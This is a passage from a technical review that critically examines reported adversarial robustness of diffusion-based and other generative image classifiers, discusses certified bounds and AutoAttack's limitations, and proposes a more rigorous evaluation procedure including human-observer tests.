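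The table gives accuracy, in percent, on 512 test images. The $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ attacks are from AutoAttack. The last column is for StAdv, which warps the image by shifting pixels slightly instead of changing their values directly.

| Classifier | No attack | $L_\infty$ 8/255 | $L_2$ 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55 | 35.94 | 76.95 | 93.55 |
| Likelihood maximisation, then an ordinary network | 87.89 | 71.68 | 75.00 | 87.50 |
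| RDC | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 | 89.45 |
| Network adversarially trained in $L_\infty$ | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 | 2.93 |
| Network adversarially trained in $L_2$ | 95.90 | 53.32 | 84.77 | 5.08 |

Even the plain diffusion classifier is far more robust than the score-based one. Against $L_2$ perturbations of size 0.5, it also beats the network adversarially trained in $L_\infty$, though not the one trained in $L_2$. Both generative classifiers use a diffusion model, but the score-based one follows a single deterministic path that starts at the exact image, while the diffusion classifier averages over noisy copies, in which the noise masks much of a small perturbation. This may explain the gap in robustness. The diffusion classifier loses robust accuracy when it skips noise levels, which fits this explanation, but nobody has isolated the cause.

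At 8/255 in $L_\infty$, however, the plain classifier misclassifies almost two thirds of images, and much of RDC's improvement comes from likelihood maximisation, which the paper acknowledges is also a form of purification. Placed in front of an ordinary discriminative network, this step gives 71.68% robust accuracy, and replacing that network with the diffusion classifier adds only 4 points. RDC's $L_\infty$ robustness therefore comes largely from purification, and later attacks have repeatedly shown that the first robustness estimates for purifiers were too high.

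The lead over adversarial training is also small for the size of the sample. RDC's 75.67% beats the $L_\infty$-trained network by 4.8 points, but with 512 images the 95% margin on RDC's score is nearly ±4 points. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes and a budget of 4/255, RDC kept 58.40% accuracy and the best adversarially trained network kept 56.64%, a difference of four or five images out of 256. The lead is larger on CIFAR-100, 53.12% to 42.67%, but that test used only 128 images. The plain diffusion classifier kept 39.06% on the same test.

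### The "optimal" classifier

The paper also makes a theoretical case that better diffusion models would be more robust. For any finite set of labelled images, one can write down the noise predictor with the smallest possible loss on that set. The classifier built from this predictor has the logit

$$f_y(x)=-\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\left\|\sum_{i\in y}s_i\,(x-x^{(i)})\right\|_2^2\right],$$

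where the sum runs over the stored images of class $y$. The weights $s_i$ add up to 1 and favour the stored images closest to the noisy input. AutoAttack failed to fool this classifier on any image, at 8/255 in $L_\infty$ or at 0.5 in $L_2$. The paper takes the 100% robust accuracy as confirmation that accurate density estimation makes classification robust.

But the stored set includes the test images. In the formula, nearly all the weight at low noise goes to the nearest stored image of each class, and the factor $\alpha_t/\sigma_t^2$ makes these low-noise terms count most. Each class's logit is therefore roughly a negative constant times the squared distance to its nearest stored image. If an attacker moves a test photograph by a distance $\varepsilon$, the original is still in the set, $\varepsilon$ away and correctly labeled. If the nearest photograph of another class was at distance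 $d$ from the original, it is at least $d-\varepsilon$ from the altered photograph, so the predicted label stays correct as long as $\varepsilon<d/2$.

A change of 8/255 to every value has an $L_2$ size of 1.74. The attack therefore fails whenever the nearest photograph of another class is more than 3.5 away, an average difference of only 16 brightness steps per value. Unrelated photographs normally differ by more than that. The 100% result shows that the photographs of different classes are well separated, and a lookup table of the test set would also have achieved it.

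If the stored set held only the training images, the same classifier would label a new photograph mainly by the training image nearest in pixel distance, which is a poor guide to what a photograph shows. A diffusion model that generalises has to depart from this optimum. Its robustness depends on how it departs, which the theorem does not cover.

### The attacks on RDC

Differentiating through likelihood maximisation requires second derivatives of the diffusion loss, which take a lot of memory. The main attack avoids this by ignoring the likelihood maximisation step when it computes the gradient, as attacks on purifiers do. This is a rough approximation, because the step can change each pixel value by as much as the attacker can.

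*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* compares this approximation with the exact gradient, but only for one step of likelihood maximisation instead of five, because of memory limits. RDC's accuracy was 69.53% under the exact gradient and 69.92% under the approximate one, a difference of two images, so the approximation is evidently good enough for one step. It may be worse for five steps, because errors can build up, and the 75.67% score comes from the five-step RDC. In the only setting where anyone has used exact gradients, RDC did slightly worse than the $L_\infty$-trained network, which scored 70.90%.

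The randomness in likelihood maximisation is another possible problem. Each step uses one randomly chosen noise level. An earlier version averaged over all the noise levels at each step, which moved the image in about the same direction on average but with less randomness. When likelihood maximisation was used in front of an ordinary network, accuracy at 8/255 was 2.34% with the averaged step and 71.68% with the random one. The paper attributes this difference to the randomness smoothing the classifier's decision surface and so removing adversarial examples. It rejects the alternative explanation, that the randomness merely defeats the attack, because the attack averaged the gradient over 100 random draws.

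A jump of 69 points from added randomness still looks suspicious, although RDC depends on it less. With the averaged step, RDC kept 73.24%, and with the random step 80.07%. (These two figures are for the slower version that evaluates each class separately. The 75.67% is for the multi-head version.)

Several other checks favour RDC:

- Repeated gradients for the same image point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.98.
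- Averaging the gradient over 5 or 10 draws did not help the attacker. On the first 64 test images, RDC kept 68.75% with 1, 5 and 10 draws.
- The gradients are about as large as those of adversarially trained networks, so they are not vanishing.

The most informative check was accidental. While developing the multi-head network, the designers trained a version with cross-entropy loss, so it learned only to give the correct class the smallest denoising error. It classified 82.48% of test images correctly, but its robust accuracy was 0% and it could generate only noise. The attack can therefore break a classifier with the same structure and the same kind of randomness. The result is also good evidence that generative training matters, because only the training loss changed, while the architecture and the form of the logits stayed the same.

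Two attacks designed for RDC were less successful than the standard one. The first adds the unconditional diffusion loss to its objective, to find altered images that are already so probable that likelihood maximisation would not change them. It tries three weights for this term, including zero, and succeeds if any of them works. RDC kept 77.54% accuracy under this attack, so the extra term seems not to have helped, which is a known risk when an attack adds two objectives.

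The second attack follows the one that broke GBZ on CIFAR-10, altering an image to make its class scores resemble those of an image from another class. RDC's accuracy was 90.04% under this attack, slightly higher than its 89.85% without any attack. The optimisation probably failed, and the paper does not report whether the scores came close to their target.

The StAdv column has the same problem. The plain diffusion classifier kept 93.55% accuracy under StAdv, the same as on unaltered images, and RDC lost only two images. The attack works in general, since it reduced both adversarially trained networks to about 5% or less. Warping may have no effect on a diffusion classifier, or the attack may have failed because it was tuned for ordinary networks, whose logits are on another scale, as happened with the constant $c$ in the Carlini-Wagner attack. Raising the limit on the warping until the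 image is unrecognisable would help to distinguish these explanations.

This affects the paper's broadest claim, that its methods beat earlier ones by over 30 points on average across different kinds of attack. RDC averages 82.38% over the three attacks, compared with 50.26% for the best earlier method in the main comparison. Without StAdv, RDC averages 78.85% and the $L_\infty$-trained network averages 70.32%.

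The paper also used different attacks on RDC and on DiffPure, a rival purifier that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. DiffPure had a published robust accuracy of 71.29% at 8/255. The paper lowered this to 44.53% using PGD with 200 steps, a large step size, exact gradients and an average over ten random draws, but it tested RDC with AutoAttack. An appendix also gives 53.52% for DiffPure under what it describes as the same evaluation setup as RDC's. If that description is right, the setup used for RDC overstated DiffPure's robustness by about 9 points, twice RDC's lead over adversarial training. An obvious next step would be to run the PGD attack on RDC.

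### Are the successful changes visible?

The paper reports no minimum distances and shows no adversarial images, but its accuracies give a rough range for the plain diffusion classifier's median adversarial distance under these attacks. The classifier is still 76.95% accurate at an $L_2$ size of 0.5, so the median is above 0.5. At 8/255 in $L_\infty$ it gets 64% of images wrong, and no change within that budget exceeds 1.74 in $L_2$, so the median is below 1.74. Carlini and Wagner's mean on an ordinary network was 0.33.

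A change of 0.5 to 1.74, spread evenly over an image, shifts each value by 2.3 to 8 brightness steps. People would probably miss changes at the lower end and might notice some at the upper end, particularly in smooth areas such as sky. So the plain diffusion classifier seems to need larger changes than an ordinary network, but a change within the usual "imperceptible" budget is enough for most photographs. For RDC, the attacks so far put the median change needed above 8/255 in $L_\infty$ and give no upper limit.

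No one appears to have tested whether the altered photographs start to look like another class. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) cites earlier work which found that diffusion classifiers' errors are unusually consistent with people's. That makes it more plausible that the changes make a photograph's class ambiguous, but an experiment like the one with controversial digits would be a much better test.

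### What one can prove about a diffusion classifier

A proof would settle the doubts about the attacks, at least for small changes. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, set out to provide one, partly because they considered it an open question whether stronger attacks would break diffusion classifiers. (An earlier version had the title *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier*.)

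Their first result is about the plain diffusion classifier and uses the averaging over noise. The network itself may react very sharply to its input, but the classifier only uses averages of its output over a cloud of noisy copies. Moving the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so the averages can hardly change. This limits how fast the class probabilities can change:

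$$|p(y|x+\delta)-p(y|x)|\le L\,\|\delta\|_2,\qquad L=\frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}+\frac{2}{\sqrt D}\right)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{w_t}{\sigma_t T},$$

where $D$ is the number of values in the image. If the correct class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the attacker has to close the gap between them. At worst, one falls and the other rises at the maximum rate $L$, so no change smaller than $(p_A-p_B)/2L$ can alter the label.

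With the constants of an actual diffusion model, this guaranteed distance can never exceed 0.39, and it averaged 0.156, which corresponds to a probability gap of only about 0.4. (For this analysis, Chen and colleagues divide the logits by the number of pixel values and noise levels, which makes the probabilities less extreme without changing the labels.) A distance of 0.156 is less than one brightness step per value if spread evenly. But on the CIFAR-10 flow of Fetaya and colleagues, an attack found a successful change of at most 0.13 for every image. The proof therefore establishes a real difference between two kinds of generative classifier, one that does not depend on the quality of the attacks.

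For stronger guarantees, Chen and colleagues turned to randomised smoothing, a general method that works with any classifier. One adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes the most common label. If the winning class gets at least a share $p_A$ of the votes and every other class at most $p_B$, the label cannot change within an $L_2$ distance of

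$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, the guaranteed radius is 0.58.

The plain diffusion classifier is unsuitable for this because it is built for clean images, and here the inputs are noisy. Chen and colleagues therefore derived an ELBO for the noisy image. In the version that worked best, the network first estimates the clean image from the noisy copy. The classifier then adds more noise to the noisy copy, denoises the result under each class label, and measures how far each reconstruction is from the first estimate. The class with the smallest weighted sum of these distances over the higher noise levels gets the vote.

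Certified accuracy is the share of test images that get the correct label with a guaranteed radius of at least the stated size. The table compares the new classifier with two others that also use smoothing. DensePure denoises each copy with a diffusion model, then classifies it with a discriminative network. It also uses extra training data.

| Smoothed classifier | $L_2$ 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
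|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier for noisy images, CIFAR-10 | 82.2 | 70.7 | 54.5 | 38.2 |
| DensePure, CIFAR-10 | 76.6 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
| Discriminative network trained on noisy images, CIFAR-10 | 61.0 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| Diffusion classifier for noisy images, ImageNet at 64×64 | 46.3 | 38.3 | 35.2 | 32.8 |

These are lower bounds on robust accuracy, so a better attack cannot reduce them. They are statistical guarantees, because a finite number of noisy copies gives only an estimate of the vote shares, but the procedure keeps the chance of error small. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues used 10,000 copies per image where earlier work had used 100,000, which puts their method at a disadvantage. For 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies shows only that $p_A$ is at least 0.9993, which limits the radius to about $3.2\sigma$. Larger radii therefore need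 more noise, which lowers accuracy. The classifier labels 91.2% of unaltered images correctly at the settings used for the first three columns, but only 77.3% at those used for a radius of 1.0.

The guarantee applies to the majority vote, which is a different classifier from both the plain diffusion classifier and RDC, so it can't confirm RDC's 75.67%. It also gives little protection against $L_\infty$ attacks, since even a certified radius of 1.0 only rules out successful $L_\infty$ changes of up to 4.6/255. A change of 1.0 spread evenly over the image is probably hard to see, so the certificates rule out many invisible attacks but don't show that the smallest successful ones are visible.

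Most of this certified accuracy comes from smoothing rather than generative classification, since smoothing gives even a discriminative network 61.0% at a radius of 0.25. The lead over DensePure is a fairer measure of what generative classification adds. That lead is consistent but not large, at between 4 and 6 points for the first three radii and less than 1 point at 1.0. Adding a diffusion classifier after a denoising step did worse than DensePure at three of the four radii where both figures are available, with 68.8%, 41.2% and 25.6% at 0.25, 0.75 and 1.0.

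### Later evaluations

Nobody outside the original group appears to have published a new attack on the diffusion classifier or RDC. RobustBench, the public leaderboard usually used to check robust classifiers, excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation when they classify an image. This rules out the diffusion classifier, which uses randomness, and RDC, which does both. Huang and colleagues explain that adaptive attacks frequently break defences that do either, and that evaluating them properly takes more care and computing time.

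The computation required also discourages outsiders from attacking RDC. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a rival purifier, reports that RDC needs several hundred times as much computation as that purifier. An attacker needs that much at every step, plus more for the gradient.

*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes, 2025) uses a diffusion model to build a discriminative classifier. The method adds noise to an image, runs the noisy image through a diffusion model trained without labels, and trains a small network to predict the label from the activations of one inner layer. It is discriminative because it never compares how well different classes explain the image. Huang and colleagues report that its robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.0% to 17.3% once the attack averaged over the random noise, but because the method is discriminative, this drop is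 not evidence against the diffusion classifier's logits.

It does show how unreliable AutoAttack can be on a model that adds random noise. The original results already contained warnings. For the version that Huang and colleagues discuss, Yagoda and colleagues list 46% accuracy under AutoAttack but 33.4% under APGD. AutoAttack includes APGD, so accuracy under AutoAttack should never be higher. Ten steps of PGD left that version's accuracy at 80.96%, almost the same as the 81% without an attack, while twenty steps reduced it to 34.05%.

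Huang and colleagues then removed the randomness by fixing the noise, and trained a linear classifier on the activations of another diffusion model. This classifier withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but much less well than adversarially trained ones. So some resistance remained when the attacker had exact, repeatable gradients. Repeating the experiment on the diffusion classifier itself, with fixed noise for every noise level and class, would remove one of the main doubts about its results.

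Research on purification gives a further reason to expect RDC's figures to fall. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an evaluation finding that earlier work had overestimated the benefit of diffusion models, and *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites evidence that PGD with averaging over random draws is more effective against such defences than AutoAttack. Both papers study purifiers placed in front of discriminative networks. The findings they cite apply directly to likelihood maximisation, but less to the plain diffusion classifier, because its gradients are easier to compute and much less random.

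Text-to-image models can also serve as diffusion classifiers, with a short text prompt for each class in place of the label. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) describes one built from Stable Diffusion and reports strong robustness on CIFAR-10 under white-box attacks and AutoAttack, even before further training. These results also come from the classifier's own designers. Stable Diffusion has an additional weak point because it compresses each image with an encoder network before adding noise. An attacker could try to alter an image until its compressed form resembles that of one from another class, as Tramèr and colleagues did with the VGG16 features that GBZ relied on.

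## How should the robustness of a generative classifier be measured?

Many of the robust accuracies reported for diffusion classifiers come from AutoAttack, whose default settings suit ordinary, deterministic networks. A test of a generative classifier can start with AutoAttack, but it needs more than that if the classifier draws random numbers, runs a search or rejects inputs.

### What AutoAttack does

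Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack because badly tuned attacks kept making defences look more robust than they were. It needs no tuning and combines four attacks:

- APGD on the cross-entropy. APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and halves them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best value has stalled.
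- APGD on a second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, a minimum-perturbation attack that uses a linear approximation of the decision boundary.
- Square Attack, a random search that reads the logits but uses no gradients. It makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

The DLR loss addresses the problem of logit scale. Write $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge z_{(3)}$ for the three largest logits. In its untargeted form, the loss is

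$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

Suppose a generative classifier gives the correct class a log-density of −9,000 and the next two classes −9,200 and −9,500. The correct class's lead of 200 nats makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish in 32-bit arithmetic, but the DLR loss is −200/500 = −0.4. Dividing every logit by 100 or adding a constant to all of them leaves the DLR loss unchanged, and it becomes positive only when the label changes.

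An attack can still raise this loss without getting any closer to an error. If the third class drops to −10,000, the DLR rises to −0.2, although the correct class still leads by 200 nats. This is a reason to attack the plain logit margin too, even though Croce and Hein found the DLR more dependable on ordinary networks. The margin also works on two-class tasks like CIFAR-binary, where the DLR is undefined because there is no third logit.

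On 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and 13 of the reductions exceeded 10 percentage points. None of AutoAttack's four attacks was reliable alone. One CIFAR-10 network kept 79.67% accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss but only 41.16% with the DLR loss, because its large logits made nearly all of the cross-entropy gradient vanish.

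For JEM, the energy-based classifier, attacks using the cross-entropy loss worked best. The original evaluation reported 47.6% accuracy at 8/255 for a version that refines each image with ten random sampling steps before labelling it. Croce and Hein computed their attack on the version without refinement, tested the altered images on the ten-step version, and measured 9.92% accuracy. Square Attack alone would have left its accuracy at 79.32%.

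### Where AutoAttack becomes unreliable

A randomised classifier may mislabel an altered image once and label it correctly the next time. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoAttackFix* that AutoAttack uses a single evaluation to decide whether a change has fooled the classifier, and so underperforms on such models. GBZ would be an extreme case, since it sometimes mislabels even unaltered digits. An attack that accepts the first error would usually save a useless change, and GBZ would label most of the saved digits correctly if they were checked again.

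Croce and Hein used a modified AutoAttack for randomised classifiers, which averages 20 gradients at each step and measures accuracy over five runs. They left out FAB because the adversarial examples it finds lie so close to the decision boundary that small random variations in the classifier's output can return them to the correct class. Carlini-Wagner examples with $\kappa=0$ have the same problem. A reported "AutoAttack accuracy" for a randomised classifier therefore means little unless the paper specifies the version.

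Transferring AutoAttack's results to another model can also overstate that model's robustness. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) explains that AutoAttack by default returns the original image whenever it fails, so if the first model is robust, most of the transferred images are unaltered. One defence appeared to keep 60.9% accuracy under such a transfer, but kept only 52.2% when Croce and colleagues instead transferred the most damaging changes APGD had found, including those that had not fooled the first model.

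*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, avoids many of these difficulties by restricting entry. Its rules, still in place in May 2026, require generally non-zero gradients and exclude randomness and inner optimisation. They make an exception for defences with concrete provable guarantees, which might admit the smoothed diffusion classifier. A normalising flow can meet all three conditions, but ABS, the deep Bayes classifiers and the usual diffusion classifiers can't. So the leaderboard provides little information about the generative classifiers with the strongest reported results, and their absence from it is no evidence that they are weak.

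Even for admissible models, RobustBench's organisers treat AutoAttack's result as an estimate that a better attack may lower. Their table lists this result and the best known robust accuracy in separate columns, and flags cases where AutoAttack may be unreliable. The MeanSparse entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first on CIFAR-10. An attack that approximated a troublesome step when computing the gradient lowered this to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of Bartoldson and colleagues' network.

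### Defences that optimise while they classify

Croce and colleagues re-evaluated nine defences that run an iterative computation, usually an optimisation, on each input before labelling it. None was a generative classifier, but the results are relevant to ABS and RDC, which also work this way. All nine defences were less robust than reported, and for four of them the reported robustness was more than twice what the re-evaluation found. Five of the defences started from an already robust network, and none of them improved on it.

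No single attack worked best on all the defences. One defence purifies the image in several gradient steps. The new attack on it averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images, instead of treating purification as if it left the image unchanged. Accuracy under this attack was 3.7%, compared with the 51.02% reported in the original paper. Nobody seems to have tried this attack on RDC, whose likelihood maximisation also takes several steps.

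Another defence adjusts each image to increase the classifier's confidence in the label it already prefers. This can't move the decision boundary, but it makes both gradients and scores uninformative. RayS, a decision-based attack that uses only the predicted label, therefore reduced accuracy to 66.6% with or without the defence, compared with the 79.2% originally reported. For a purifier built on a score-based generative model, the original evaluation reported 69.71% accuracy under attack, but it approximated a gradient that could be computed directly. Accuracy fell to 33.7% when the attack differentiated through the whole procedure and averaged 200 gradients at each step.

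### A test procedure

These failures, together with those in the earlier evaluations of generative classifiers, suggest the following procedure.

1. Attack the logit margin and the DLR as well as the cross-entropy, and try every wrong class as a target. The cross-entropy may saturate, and an untargeted attack may follow the wrong class.
2. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, search for $c$ separately for each image. The right value depends on the scale of the logits, which varies between classifiers and between images. If the smallest $c$ that works is at the edge of the range, widen the range.
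3. Average gradients over the model's randomness until more draws stop helping, and score the altered images on fresh draws. Decide beforehand how often a change must fool the classifier to count. Then repeat the attack with the random draws fixed. When Croce and colleagues did this for one defence, accuracy went from 58.4% to 56.4%, so randomness had contributed little. A large drop would mean that the randomness had been obstructing the attack.
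4. Differentiate through any inner optimisation. If that takes too much memory, justify the approximation, for example by moving the image slightly along the approximate gradient and checking that the true margin shrinks.
5. Add attacks without gradients, including a decision-based one. Logit scale and saturation can't affect an attack that sees only labels. On the flow classifier of Fetaya and colleagues, only the Boundary Attack revealed how easily small changes could get past the detector. If the classifier is randomised, use the majority label over several draws.
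6. Keep the worst result for each image, because attacks succeed on different images. Two attacks in AutoAttack left one CIFAR-10 network with 33.61% and 31.19% accuracy, but the full ensemble left it with 29.35%.
7. Design an attack for this particular classifier, starting from the terms in its score that actually differ between classes. That is how Tramèr and colleagues broke GBZ.

Croce and colleagues add a useful check on the last step. An adaptive attack should do better than its non-adaptive counterpart, and it is faulty if it does worse. Both attacks designed specifically for RDC did worse than the standard one, so RDC's resistance to them is almost no evidence that it is robust.

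The procedure is slow. One diffusion classifier took 9.76 seconds per image, and at that speed Square Attack's 5,000 queries would take more than 13 hours for each image on which the attack fails. There is little basis for choosing which parts of the procedure to drop. According to *Less is more*, nobody had studied in detail how much AutoAttack gains from its ensemble, its random starts and its averaging over randomness, although all three are common.

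Testing fewer images thoroughly is usually better than testing many with a weak attack. A small sample can be enough to show that a classifier has almost no robustness, as it was for the score-based classifier, but it is much less useful for showing that one robust classifier is slightly better than another.

### Bounds from both sides

However thorough the procedure, it yields only an upper bound. For each image, let $u(x)$ be the smallest successful change found by any attack and $l(x)$ the distance below which a proof rules out any successful change. The true distance $r(x)$ satisfies

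$$l(x)\le r(x)\le u(x).$$

The same ordering holds for the medians over a test set, and for the certified, true and attacked accuracies at any budget. The bounds must be for the same classifier, norm and images.

The gap between accuracy under attack and provable accuracy can be very small. For one MNIST network, Croce and Hein measured 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 0.3, and a proof guarantees 93.32%. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between these figures, and no future attack can lower the measured accuracy by more than 0.64 points. The network is discriminative and was trained to make such proofs possible.

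For the plain diffusion classifier, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is almost as wide as it could be. At an $L_2$ size of 0.5, it kept 76.95% accuracy under attack, but its certified accuracy is zero because its certificate can never exceed 0.39. The gap may come from a weak attack, a loose proof or both, and we can't tell which from its width. We could find out how loose the proof is by applying it to a classifier whose true distances are known, such as the one for two round Gaussians.

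Wide gaps between the lower and upper bounds also make classifiers harder to compare. One classifier is certainly more robust than another on a given image only if its *lower* bound exceeds the other's *upper* bound. Nearly every ranking of generative and discriminative classifiers compares upper bounds instead, which assumes that the attacks came equally close to each classifier's true robustness.

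### The whole curve

The distances $u(x)$ from a minimum-perturbation attack give the accuracy under attack at every budget $\varepsilon$, as well as the median distance. If $u(x)$ is set to 0 for images that the classifier already mislabels, the accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of images with $u(x)>\varepsilon$. The median distance is the budget at which this accuracy falls to 50%.

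Measuring accuracy at a single perturbation budget can hide a classifier's robustness to smaller perturbations. The ten-step version of JEM labels about 91% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy is 48.0% at a budget of 4/255 but only 9.9% at the usual 8/255. The ranking of two classifiers can also reverse as the budget changes, as it did for Binary ABS. Huang and colleagues plotted accuracy over a range of budgets for their linear classifier on diffusion features, and found that it had an advantage over an ordinary network only for small perturbations.

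### A classifier with a detector

If the classifier can reject inputs, an attack should count as successful only when the altered image is both misclassified and accepted. The joint robust accuracy at $\varepsilon$ is then the share of test images for which no attack succeeds with a change of size at most $\varepsilon$. Multiplying an error rate from one attack by a detection rate from another doesn't give this figure, because the changes that fool the classifier best may be the easiest to detect. For the same reason, the attack must also try changes smaller than $\varepsilon$, as the results for GFZ at 0.2 and 0.3 showed.

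For logit detection, both conditions use the same units. To get an image accepted as the wrong class $t$, whose rejection threshold is $\tau_t$, the attack can maximise

$$\min\left(z_t-\max_{i\ne t}z_i,\;\;z_t-\tau_t\right),$$

and it has succeeded once this is positive. A sum of the two terms is a worse objective. If the target class leads by 100 nats but its log-density is 90 below the threshold, the sum is +10, although the detector rejects the image. The minimum is −90, so the attack keeps working on the condition that it has not met.

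Joint scoring has a loophole, because a classifier that rejects every input can never be fooled. The rules of AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* (2018) closed it: if a model failed to classify a legitimate input, that input counted as an adversarial example. A less drastic remedy is to fix the share of unaltered images that the detector may reject, say at 5%, and to report accuracy on unaltered images with those rejections counted as errors. Reporting the smallest change that makes the detector reject a correctly labelled image is also useful, because some attackers may only want to stop the system from answering.

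### What only people can settle

Norms and robust accuracy don't measure whether people notice a change or whether it makes the image look like another class. Testing this with human observers requires a random sample of all the successful minimum-perturbation examples, rather than examples picked by the researchers. Observers should not know the original label, the classifier's new label or which classifier the image fooled. Each observer should see only one version of an image, because someone who has just seen an original image of a 4, for example, will probably still see a 4 in the changed version.

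Including unperturbed images at random shows how often people disagree with the recorded label anyway. If 8% of answers on untouched digits differ from the label, an 8% disagreement rate on attacked digits is no evidence that the attack changed how people read them. Two further controls, random noise of the same norm and attacks of the same norm on a discriminative classifier, would separate the effect of the generative model from the effect of changing the image by that much.

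People also need to be able to answer "neither". Wei and colleagues asked for a digit from 0 to 9 on every image, so even an unrecognisable one received a digit. If people must choose between 4 and 9, their answers could split evenly for both a meaningless scribble and a true hybrid. If they can also answer "neither", most would presumably choose it for the scribble, while their answers for the hybrid would still be split between 4 and 9.

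A separate group should judge whether the images look altered, because asking this prompts people to look for flaws. With 20 observers per image, an even split has a 95% margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so it is hard to tell a truly ambiguous digit from one that most people would call a 4. Researchers should decide before the experiment what split counts as ambiguous and collect enough answers to detect it.
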